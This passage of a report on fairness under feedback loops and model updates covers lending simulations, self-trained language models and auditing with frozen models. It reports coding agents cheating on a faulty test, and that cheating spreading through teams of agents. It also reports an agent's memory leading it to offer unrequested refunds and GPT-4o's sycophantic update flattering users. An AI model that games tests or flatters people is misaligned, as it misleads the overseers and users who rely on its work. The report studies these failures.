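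A stable model can still be unfair. In the lending example, the gap between the groups began at 40 percentage points and ended at 50, so the bank's pricing created a fifth of the final gap. Yet the stable model's predictions match actual repayment exactly, so an auditor comparing the two would find no error. A model chosen for the lowest possible error would widen the gap further, because more extreme outcomes are easier to predict. It would predict repayment rates of 83% and 17% and push the actual rates to about 77% and 23%.

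*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives two more examples. In the first, 70% of users belong to group A and 30% to group B, the groups need opposite outputs, and people leave when the system serves them badly. The model starts closer to what A needs, so B's share falls to 26% after one round and 21% after two, until only A remains. The final model makes no errors because the users it served badly have left. In the second example, applicants can raise their scores without becoming better qualified, and group A has far more means to do so. The model raises its threshold in response. Once this process settles, the model classifies everyone in group A correctly but only 88% of group B. The other 12% of group B are qualified applicants whom it rejects.

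Applying a standard fairness method each time a model is retrained doesn't reliably help. Jin and colleagues show that common ways of penalizing unequal error between groups, or of giving more weight to the worse-served group, can stop retraining from converging. They propose alternatives that keep the process stable, but only if people don't change their behavior too much in response to the model.

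### A fairness rule with harmful later effects

The rule that an organisation adopts to protect a group can itself have delayed consequences. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, simulated lending with a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They assumed that a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. An applicant who repays with probability *p* can therefore expect a change of

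75*p* − 150(1 − *p*),

which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. A loan to someone with an 80% chance of repaying adds 30 points on average, while a loan to someone with a 60% chance takes away 15.

If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying. A bank that simply maximises profit lends only to people who can expect to gain. Statistical parity requires it to lend to Black and white applicants at the same rate. In the simulation, the bank met this rule by lending to many Black applicants who were likely to default, and the Black group's average score fell. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent so cautiously that parity did not lower the group's average score. Equalising true-positive rates did not lower it in either case.

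This result holds for one round of lending, and the model assumes that a rejection leaves an applicant's score unchanged. Over longer periods, it can reverse. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated repeated lending and found that parity harmed the advantaged group for a time but eventually left everyone better off. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask when a fairer policy ends up better for both the lender and the applicants, once each policy has reshaped the population. For rules that help the worst-off group without reducing anyone's access, they prove that a large enough weight on fairness achieves this if one condition holds. Lending to disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point must leave them in a state that costs the lender less than the state they would be in after a rejection.

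They also warn that if a lender measures success only by its prediction errors, its results may improve because applicants have become less qualified and are now easy to reject correctly.

These studies disagree largely about how a loan affects the extra people who receive one under the rule. Parity builds up the group's credit if the loans mostly pay for training or a car to get to work, but damages it if they mostly end in debt. Liu and colleagues had to assume these effects, but a lender can measure them by following those borrowers. Their study is a good reason to do so, but not to abandon fairness rules in general, especially as they also found that harm is less likely when the bank has been underestimating the disadvantaged group.

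### Models trained on earlier models' output

Language models enter a similar loop when developers train them on text generated by earlier models, whether on purpose or because so much of the web now contains it. (Training on users' ratings creates another loop.) In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested how this affects gender bias. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 occupations. They then had the model generate new biographies, trained it on them, and repeated the cycle five times. After each round, they had it choose between two occupations for each person, and combined the differences in true-positive rate between men's and women's biographies into one gap score.

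When the model continued the openings of real biographies, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 16.1 to 10.6 over the same rounds, so a developer who watched only perplexity would have thought training was going well. But the researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and model-written text is easier to predict, so part of the drop doesn't reflect a better model.

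A second version gave the model three real biographies as examples and let it write the rest. The gap score rose to 18.8 by the second round and then fell to 13.5. The fall was not a recovery, because the model's accuracy at naming occupations had also dropped, from 80% to 72%, and its score on a general knowledge test had fallen to 25%, about what guessing would achieve. The experiment used one very small model, and its gap scores moved up and down between rounds. It supports the claim that bias can grow before other damage is obvious, but it can't show how fast this would happen in a large commercial model that also trains on plenty of human text.

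### Learning without retraining

Some systems change their behaviour while the model's weights stay fixed, because they draw on stored memories or on examples they are given. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a famous early case of a system picking up bad behaviour from its users. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, reported that Microsoft unveiled Tay on a Wednesday in March 2016 and apologised that Friday for its "offensive and hurtful tweets". Users had sent it many racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Some of the worst posts repeated what users had told Tay to say, so the case is clearer evidence of the danger of letting strangers supply a system's examples than of how learning goes wrong.

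AI agents often keep written notes on past tasks and consult them later. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a customer service agent that began to offer refunds nobody had asked for, because its memory linked certain actions with past success. The change could come abruptly after a particular incident. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tested notes that agents wrote after finishing tasks. Many helped on similar tasks but did harm where they no longer applied, and broad lessons did more harm than specific ones. *KEEPER* (2026) describes how a false claim survives as an agent repeatedly rewrites its own memory. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for harm from flawed memories, covers 36 types of risk in seven domains.

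When AI agents work in teams, one agent's output becomes an example for another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, which counted as cheating, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. In most team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The figures below come from separate experiments with gpt-5.6-luna.

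| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Even in the first round, when the team's record was empty and agents had no example of cheating to follow, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of 68 single agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not read it.

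The cheating carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% compared with 32%).

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating did not always persist.

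Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The models that did copy may have taken the label as permission, or they may have copied because the example supplied a method that worked when honest code could not. Changing only the label had a large effect, which supports the first explanation. Models also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second.

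Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming tasks with a faulty test, so the percentages do not apply to other work. No one tested whether agents copy unfair treatment of people. But the finding should worry an employer whose agents screen job applicants and read one another's accepted decisions. In these experiments, checking each agent on its own would have shown a cheating rate of 7%.

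### Remedies and what they cost

A lender can break the loop of selective labels by approving a small random share of the applicants its model would reject. In the two-group example, 200 such loans would very probably have revealed that the second group was a good risk. The cost depends on how often the model is right. Suppose 60% of rejected applicants would repay, and a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. The lender would need about 1,000 loans to estimate the repayment rate to within 3 percentage points, and its net loss on them would equal the earnings from 1,000 repaid loans. About 400 borrowers would also default and suffer the damage to their credit that Liu and colleagues describe.

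Valdrighi and colleagues note the ethical objection to random exploration. A standard example is a court that decides bail by tossing a coin. The objection is much weaker when the random decision gives people something they would not otherwise get and the organisation bears the loss. A bank could lend to randomly chosen applicants it would otherwise reject, and forgive part of the debt of those who default. Police could send a fixed share of patrols to randomly chosen districts, which would mean spending some time in quieter places, though residents may not regard an extra patrol as a benefit.

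An organisation can keep a held-out population by continuing to use the old process for the pilot's comparison group after the pilot ends, so that it always has some cases the model has not shaped. Amsterdam had no such group even in its live pilot. If the new system is better, people in the held-out group are worse off, so the group should be no larger than the comparison requires. The group also has the old process's blind spots, since a human loan officer, like a model, never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Published tests of this remedy against feedback loops are hard to find.

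Independent outcome data come from a source that the system's decisions don't control. Lum and Isaac used public health data on drug use, instead of arrests, to estimate where drug crime happened. A lender might ask a credit bureau whether applicants it rejected went on to repay other lenders. Such data cost money, intrude on privacy and seldom match the organisation's own data. *Hidden Tails* points out that even within LendingClub's files, the company may have reduced the loan amount listed for an accepted applicant, while the amount listed for a rejected applicant is the full sum requested.

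Reweighting is cheaper because it uses existing records. If people of a certain kind had a 10% chance of approval, each one who got a loan counts ten times, to stand for the nine who did not. This is the same principle as the urn correction. It fails when the chance of approval is zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) observes that the chance is often zero, since experts who all agree to reject a type of case will never approve one. Very small chances are nearly as bad, because the result then depends on a handful of people.

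Reweighting also goes wrong when the decision-maker knew something the records leave out. If a judge released only the defendants who seemed reliable in court, those defendants will be poor stand-ins for detained defendants with identical records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in such a case the data can at best narrow the answer to a range.

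Two recent methods try to work within these limits. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that simple fixes do not guarantee fairness. Its method combines observed outcomes with predictions of the missing ones, adjusting for how reliable those predictions are. In partly simulated tests, it performed nearly as well as a system that could see every true outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) plans for the worst case among rejected applicants and tests this approach on the lending setting of Liu and colleagues. Both sets of results come from environments whose rules the researchers wrote, and neither method has the direct evidence that a few hundred real loans would provide. An organisation that has rejected everyone in some group should therefore pay for exploration or outside data before relying on a statistical correction.

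The last remedy is to limit what a system may learn. An organisation can keep the model fixed between reviewed updates, reserve a share of human-written text for training, or stop agents from storing a lesson until it has passed a test on other tasks, as *When Should Agents Remember?* proposes. For teams of agents, Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if the record already showed it as accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the record seems an obvious precaution, but Vaid did not test whether it would stop the copying.

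Strict limits also have a drawback, because a system that learns nothing can't adapt when the people it serves change, as the hospital example showed.

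## How retraining changes errors between groups, and how to measure it

Models go out of date, so organisations retrain them on newer data. They usually adopt a new version because it makes fewer errors overall. But the overall error rate doesn't show which groups now see fewer errors and which see more, so an update can make a system worse for one group and still pass as an improvement.

### Negative flips

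A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the terms in work on image classifiers. An update's gain in accuracy is its share of positive flips minus its share of negative ones. A gain of 2 points can therefore come from 2% positive flips and no negative ones, or from 12% positive flips and 10% negative ones.

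Retraining causes flips even when nothing else changes. Yan and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice on the same data, starting from different random weights. Each version labelled 78.3% of the test images correctly, but the two disagreed on 10.4% of all test images. If positive and negative flips were equally common, switching from one version to the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of images without improving accuracy.

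Suppose a new version of a system produces 3% negative flips and 5% positive flips among 10,000 people, so accuracy rises by 2 points. Group B makes up 20% of these people but has two thirds of the negative flips and only a tenth of the positive ones.

| | People | Newly wrong | Newly right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 100 | 450 | +4.4 points |
| Group B | 2,000 | 200 | 50 | −7.5 points |
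| Everyone | 10,000 | 300 | 500 | +2.0 points |

If the groups had equal accuracy before the update, they are now almost 12 points apart.

A new error is no worse in itself than an old one that persists, and an organisation that rejected any update with a negative flip could hardly ever update its model. But developers can make negative flips rarer. Yan and colleagues penalised the new model for departing from the old model's output, with extra weight on the images that the old model had got right. This cut negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% and left the error rate at about 30%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) extends this work to models that must also learn new categories. These methods reduce the total number of negative flips, but group B could still receive most of those that remain.

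### Why new errors can fall on one group

Retraining can change errors between groups when it adds a new kind of data that exists for only some people. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, using 78,475 visits to a US emergency department. Three hours after each patient arrived, their models predicted whether the hospital would admit them. By then, 83% of patients had laboratory results. The researchers retrained an older model on its original inputs, and made a second update that also used the laboratory results. Each version put the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk on an alert list. The table shows the share of admitted patients who were on each version's list.

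| Admitted patients | Original inputs | Laboratory results added | Results added, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With results | 37.5% | 41.6% | 39.8% |
| Without results | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| All | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |

The update caught more patients overall but missed nearly all the admitted patients whom staff had not yet tested. A typical test set had 889 of these patients, and the list caught about 167 of them after ordinary retraining and 38 after the update.

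The main reason was that the model had learned that untested patients tend to be less ill. This is true on average, since the hospital admitted 23% of them, compared with 45% of all patients. The update estimated their average risk at 27%, which was more accurate than the 34% from ordinary retraining, so it would have done better on a calibration check. But it was no better at identifying which untested patients were ill, and it moved many of them down the ranking, behind patients with test results. Only 1.3% of untested patients were on the alert list, compared with 7.2% after ordinary retraining.

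Changes to the model itself did not solve the problem. Siddappa and colleagues froze the old model and added only a term for the laboratory data. Untested patients stayed in the same order relative to each other, but tested patients still moved ahead of them, and the list included 7.3% of untested admitted patients. Separate thresholds worked because they gave untested patients the same share of the list as before. All these results held at a second hospital, where the list included 4.9% of untested admitted patients with the update, 22.6% with ordinary retraining and 22.4% with separate thresholds.

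The update caught about three more tested patients for each additional untested patient it missed. Even so, a hospital has little reason to accept that trade, because separate thresholds recovered the loss with an overall drop of only 0.3 points. These thresholds did not control how alerts were distributed within the untested group. At the first hospital, they caught 11.7% of untested Black patients who were later admitted, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining.

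More data of the same kind can also help some groups and harm others. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained intensive-care models on 1,000 patients from one US hospital and then added 1,000 from another. At one of the 12 hospitals, extra data from any source raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Choosing hospitals with more patients from a group did not reliably help that group. Each test used only 400 patients, so the results for small groups are noisy, but they do not support the common assumption that more data will fix a disparity.

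Some of the change is due to chance in which data the model is trained on. According to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), models retrained on different samples often differ much more in the gap between groups' selection rates than in accuracy. A developer can therefore train several models and, among those that are equally accurate, choose one with a small gap.

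### Evidence from repeated updates

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained three models on 172,345 operations performed in 2013 at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The models predicted whether a patient would die, be readmitted unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. The researchers then tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023 on almost 1.6 million further operations. They left one set of models unchanged and updated another whenever an automatic detector found that predicted risks no longer matched actual outcomes. This happened twice for deaths, six times for readmissions and four times for pneumonia.

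Updating had no consistent effect on disparities. The gap in accuracy between men and women grew in all three original models. Updates returned the gap to about its initial size for readmissions, slowed its growth for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updates improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the new gap.

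In one case, updating the pneumonia model left a wider gap between men and women than not updating it. The original model's risk estimates became less reliable for men but not for women, which narrowed the gap. The updates improved the estimates more for men than for women. The detector and the updates used pooled data from all patients, and men had ten times as many operations as women. It would be odd to call the wider gap a harm, since the original model's gap narrowed only because its estimates for men got worse.

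Which group the models appeared to favour also depended on the measure. In 2013 the models were 9 to 12.5 points more accurate for women than for men, but their true-positive rate was lower for women, by 14 points in the readmission model and 18 points in the pneumonia model.

Every update in this study was a recalibration, which changes the risk that a model assigns to a score but largely keeps patients ranked in the same order. Full retraining can reorder them, so it could change the gaps between groups more than Davis and colleagues observed. They also tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, so the evidence that outcomes varied is stronger than the evidence for any single outcome.

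Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) studied full retraining in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*. They used about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks would include more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar. They divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and compared four strategies. The table gives the average gap in true-positive rates between two groups, in percentage points.

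| Groups compared by | No retraining | Latest batch only | Random sample of past data | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregiver's education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest batch consistently made disparities worse, but their averages only partly support this. Compared with retraining on all past data, using the latest batch gave larger gaps for age, education and income, but it gave the smallest gap of all for sex. The random sample was no larger than one batch but did about as well as the full history, so the weakness of the latest batch seems to be its narrow range of patients rather than its size.

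This evidence is thin because each dataset had only 99 to 181 patients, or about 17 to 30 per batch, and even the best models were weak, with an average AUC of 0.65 (guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1). Predictions also flipped often for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, and for 5.4% of children from lower-income homes and 3.6% of those from higher-income homes, but with 496 patients each difference amounts to a handful of people. The study gives a modest reason to keep a broad range of past data when retraining, unless the link between features and outcomes has changed so much that old records are misleading.

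### Comparing with a frozen model

Davis and colleagues could separate the effect of updating from the effect of time because they kept the original models running. An organisation that only compares the gap before and after an update can't do this, and property taxes in Cook County, Illinois, show how misleading that comparison could be. The county, which includes Chicago, values homes every three years and had long valued cheap homes at a higher fraction of their sale price than expensive ones. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied a new machine-learning model that the county introduced in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

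The model removed about half of the relative over-valuation of cheap homes in Chicago but had no detectable effect in the southern suburbs, where the problem had been just as bad in 2017. Liu attributes most of this difference to the housing market. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods but rose by only about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. This alone reduced the over-valuation of cheap homes by almost a fifth while the 2017 valuations were still in force. Then, in 2023, prices stalled where they had risen fastest, so the new valuations there were too high. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the effects of these price changes to the model.

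The solution is to keep the old version as a frozen model and have both versions score the same cases. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, set out how to do this over several reporting periods. The auditor collects fresh cases with known outcomes in each period. Nobody may have used these cases to train a model or to decide on an update. The quantity of interest is

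*D* = average over all periods of (|updated model's gap| − |frozen model's gap|).

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a gap counts, whichever group does better. The auditor calculates *D* separately for true-positive and false-positive rates. A negative *D* means that updating made the average gap smaller than it would have been with the old model.

In the hospital example, the frozen model eventually finds 74% of real cases in group A and 65% in group B, a gap of 9 points. An update that finds 76% and 72% has a gap of 4 points, so *D* for that period is −5. An update that finds 67% and 65% has a gap of 2 points, so *D* is −7, a better score even though the update misses more cases in group A and finds no more in group B.

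Ceross and Zhu found a real example of this problem in US Census data on employment. On average across 29 states, updating reduced the gap in false-positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 points, but it also raised the rate for Black people by 0.6 points. When they recalculated the gap from the same predictions, weighting each record by the number of people it represents, they found that updating had widened it by 0.5 points.

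### Why small samples hide a change

Even with the right comparison, the estimate of *D* can be systematically wrong. Suppose a model has the same true-positive rate in both groups. Chance might put group A ahead by 2 points in one sample and group B ahead by 2 points in the next. These differences cancel if the auditor keeps their signs, but with absolute values both count as a gap of 2. The model will therefore seem to have a gap when it has none, and this false gap will be larger, on average, in smaller samples.

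In an example from Ceross and Zhu, the frozen model's rate is 50% in both groups, while the updated model's is 50% in one and 55% in the other. Updating has therefore added 5 points to the gap. With 500 real cases from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, the frozen model's gap will average 1.99 points instead of 0, and the updated model's 5.04 instead of 5. The average estimate is

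5.04 − 1.99 = 3.05 points.

With 100 and 400 cases, it would be only 1.7 points. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate much less variable but still centred on 3.05, so the auditor becomes more confident in the wrong figure. A standard 95% interval contained the true value in only 12% of 2,000 simulated audits of this kind, although 58% of the audits still correctly found that the gap had grown.

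This matters most for a model that was fair at launch. Its true gap is close to zero, so its measured gap is mostly noise, and the harm an update does will look smaller than it is. Similarly, an update that removes a real 5-point gap will seem to remove only about 3 points. Small samples must also have inflated the gaps in the diabetes study, since some gap would have appeared even between groups with identical rates.

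### Claims that an update reduced bias

How an auditor calculates the margin of error can also change the audit's conclusion. Ceross and Zhu simulated 20 histories in which a developer updated a model at fixed intervals while the data for one group drifted. They audited each history 100 times, using 1,250 new cases in each of ten periods. They counted a change as a reduction only if the whole 95% interval lay below −0.5 points, and as an increase only if it all lay above +0.5. Because the data were simulated, they could closely approximate the true change.

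They compared two common intervals. Both start by redrawing the audit's cases at random 10,000 times and recalculating *D* each time. The percentile interval covers the middle 95% of those results, and the basic interval mirrors that range around the original estimate. If the estimate is −2 and the percentile interval runs from −3 to +0.5, the basic interval runs from −4.5 to −1. Both are 3.5 points wide, but only the basic interval lies entirely below zero, which counts as a reduction. The results for true-positive rates were as follows.

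| 2,000 audits | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.20% | 84.55% |
| Correct conclusions | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive audits | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The basic interval led to five times as many conclusions, but 10% of them were wrong, compared with 4% for the percentile interval. In 13 of the 43 wrong cases, it indicated a reduction that had not happened. A company that wanted to claim an update had reduced bias could greatly improve its chances by switching methods after seeing the data. Neither method is always better. In the example of the 5-point increase, the basic interval contained the true value 69% of the time, compared with 12% for the percentile interval.

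So a claim of reduced bias means little unless the company chose its method and margin in advance and can show that the method suits its data. The experiment covered only simulated histories of simple models, and the choice of interval had smaller and less consistent effects on false-positive rates. But it also shows that an honest claim can require a lot of evidence, since the more cautious method was inconclusive 96% of the time even with 12,500 cases per audit.

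### When the owner can keep changing the model

Ceross and Zhu's method applies to updates that have already happened. An outside auditor may need several months to examine a model, and the owner may want to replace it in the meantime. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask what the auditor can still certify if that happens. An earlier method by Yan and Zhang required the owner to keep the model's decisions on the audit cases unchanged, which in practice ruled out any real update.

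In Ajarra and Basu's approach, the auditor sees a sample of the current model's decisions but not the model. The model's owner declares a class of models it may switch to, such as random forests. The auditor checks statistical parity, measured as the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions. In weak auditing, the auditor estimates this gap and finds one model in the declared class that matches it, within a chosen tolerance and with a chosen probability of success. In strong auditing, the auditor identifies every matching model in the class, so the owner can switch to any of them without changing the audited gap.

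The number of cases this takes depends on how many different ways models in the class can treat the groups. Ajarra and Basu measure this with what they call the statistical parity (SP) dimension. Take two applicants from group A and one from group B. Simple models can approve or reject these three people in eight combinations. But parity depends only on approval rates. Group A's rate can be 0%, 50% or 100%, and group B's can be 0% or 100%, so the difference between them has only five possible values. The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of the largest such count, or about 2.3 here. The VC dimension, the usual measure of a class's complexity, is based on all eight combinations and equals 3.

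Ajarra and Basu prove that weak auditing is possible exactly when the SP dimension is finite. The number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the SP dimension, and roughly quadruples when the tolerance is halved. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, so an auditor can check parity without learning enough to reconstruct the model, though this may not reduce the number of cases by much. If the declared class has an infinite VC dimension, neither kind of audit is possible, so an owner who reserves the right to switch to any model can't obtain such a certificate.

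Strong auditing is much harder, because a realistic class contains infinitely many models. The researchers sampled models from the class and estimated what share matched. They tested this on the COMPAS data and school records, starting with a simple model that could be replaced by a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points for COMPAS and 0.8 points for the school data, both above their half-point tolerance.

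Such a certificate could support advance approval of updates, since an owner would know which changes preserve the audited gap. But it covers only one measure in one population. In the invented bank example, classifiers A and C both preselect 30% of each group. Switching from C to A would preserve parity but lower the true-positive rate from 70% to 30% in both groups. A regulator who cares about errors would also have to audit error rates.

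### A test before each update

An organisation should compare the new model with the old one on fresh labelled cases before release. If a developer trains ten candidates and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups on a test set, that gap will be small partly by luck, so the final check needs cases that played no part in the choice. The team should also compare people who have any newly added data with people who lack it. The emergency department's update would have looked good in a check by race or sex that didn't separate these patients.

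A team needs far fewer cases if both models score the same ones. In the example of 10,000 people, 10% of group B were negative flips and 2.5% were positive flips. If the old model was right about 80% of the group, the team would need about 170 cases from group B to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in accuracy. With a separate sample for each model, it would need about 500 cases per model. For a true-positive rate, all 170 must be people who have the disease, so if one patient in 20 has it, the team would have to find out whether about 3,400 members of group B have the disease.

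The team should set its margin before it sees any results, based on how large a loss would matter to the people affected. Setting a margin for each group's own rates is better than setting one only for the gap between groups. The Census update would have passed a limit on the gap alone, even though it raised false positives among Black people, and the pneumonia update could have failed one, even though it mainly repaired predictions for men. A strict margin requires many cases. If a group's true rate has not changed and 5% of its cases flip each way, the team needs about 2,000 cases from that group to be reasonably sure of ruling out a fall of 2 percentage points.

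The test report should give each group's true-positive and false-positive rates under both models, with the number of cases behind each rate. Ceross and Zhu also ask auditors to state exactly what they compared, how they sampled and labelled the cases, how they calculated the interval, and which margin and decision rule they used.

The rule should allow for an inconclusive result. Such a result does not show that the update is safe or that the old model is, and the old model may be getting worse, as the models at the Veterans Affairs hospitals did. The team can then collect more cases, or release the update to a small share of people and keep the frozen model running beside it, in addition to any continuous alarms. If the new model's decisions determine whose outcomes the organisation sees, as in lending, this comparison will also need some randomly approved cases.

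## Updates to general-purpose models

An organisation can test an update in this way only if it knows the update is coming and can still run the old version. A hospital that controls its own model can ensure both, but a firm that builds its product on another company's language model may be unable to ensure either, because the supplier decides when the model changes and what to tell customers.

### What can change behind the same name

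A chatbot's answer depends on several layers of software. The supplier can change any of them and keep the same product name.

| Layer | What it does | What a change might do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's output | Shift behaviour on any topic, including ones the developer did not mean to affect |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user's message | Alter its tone or its limits within minutes |
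| Safety filters | Block certain requests or answers | Block harmless messages in one dialect more often than in another |
| Tools and sources | Supply search results, posts or files | Bring in text from hostile writers |
| Memory | Stores notes on earlier conversations | Make answers depend on what the system has recorded about a person |

Suppliers also train models on users' ratings, which changes the weights. This creates a feedback loop, because each new version gives more of the kind of answer that users liked in the previous one. Bias can also build up in a model's memory, a process that *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) examines.

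When a supplier updates a general-purpose model, the change reaches every product that uses the current version. Suppose 100 employers use hiring tools built on one model, and an update makes it rate older applicants lower. All 100 tools change at once, so an older applicant rejected by one employer will face the same bias at the others. The tools still run normally, so no error message alerts the employers.

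The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation held workshops on monitoring in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found it hard to keep up with rapid releases from vendors and to check new features against their own policies in time. Developers also may not know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them.

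### What a fixed set of tests leaves out

A system that flags patients does one job, and testers can calculate its error rates. But people ask a chatbot to draft references, explain symptoms or settle arguments, and many of these tasks have no single right answer. Even for one task, a developer might test how a model describes people in 20 occupations, from eight groups, in ten languages, with five phrasings of each request, which makes 8,000 prompts. The same prompt can produce different answers, so the developer runs each one 30 times and has 240,000 answers to score.

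A random sample of that size would be more than enough to describe average use, but a test suite contains only the cases its writers thought of, in the words they chose. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of image generators, found that the more capable models varied more with the phrasing of a prompt, and recommends using at least three to five phrasings for each occupation. Published tests are also weak because models easily memorise fixed questions with known answers, as *When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) points out.

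Tests also miss rare faults. If 1,000 tests produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If each user had one conversation a week, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 1.5 million failures a week.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI wrote that statement after it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

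OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, often testing many small changes separately and then combining them. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

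Suppose, for example, that training scores answers from 0 to 10 on a main signal and on users' ratings. A candid answer gets 8 on the main signal and 4 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9.

| Weight given to users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 6.8 | 6.9 |

If two changes each add 10 percentage points to a starting weight of 10%, the candid answer still ranks first after either change alone, but the flattering answer ranks first after both. A developer who tested the changes separately would therefore find nothing wrong.

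The combined model passed OpenAI's checks. Its results on automated tests were generally good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were working on related problems. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

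The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it started a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then revised its release process. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over problems such as deception, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also said it would sometimes let interested users try a model early. OpenAI had not announced this update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, so it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

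The trial with users failed for a reason that also matters for bias. An average rating can hide harm to a minority, and people may enjoy flattery that harms them. For example, a user might well give a thumbs-up to a model that confirms their unfounded fears. OpenAI's account does not compare effects on different kinds of user, so readers can't tell from it whether the harm fell mainly on vulnerable people.

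### Grok's instructions in July 2025

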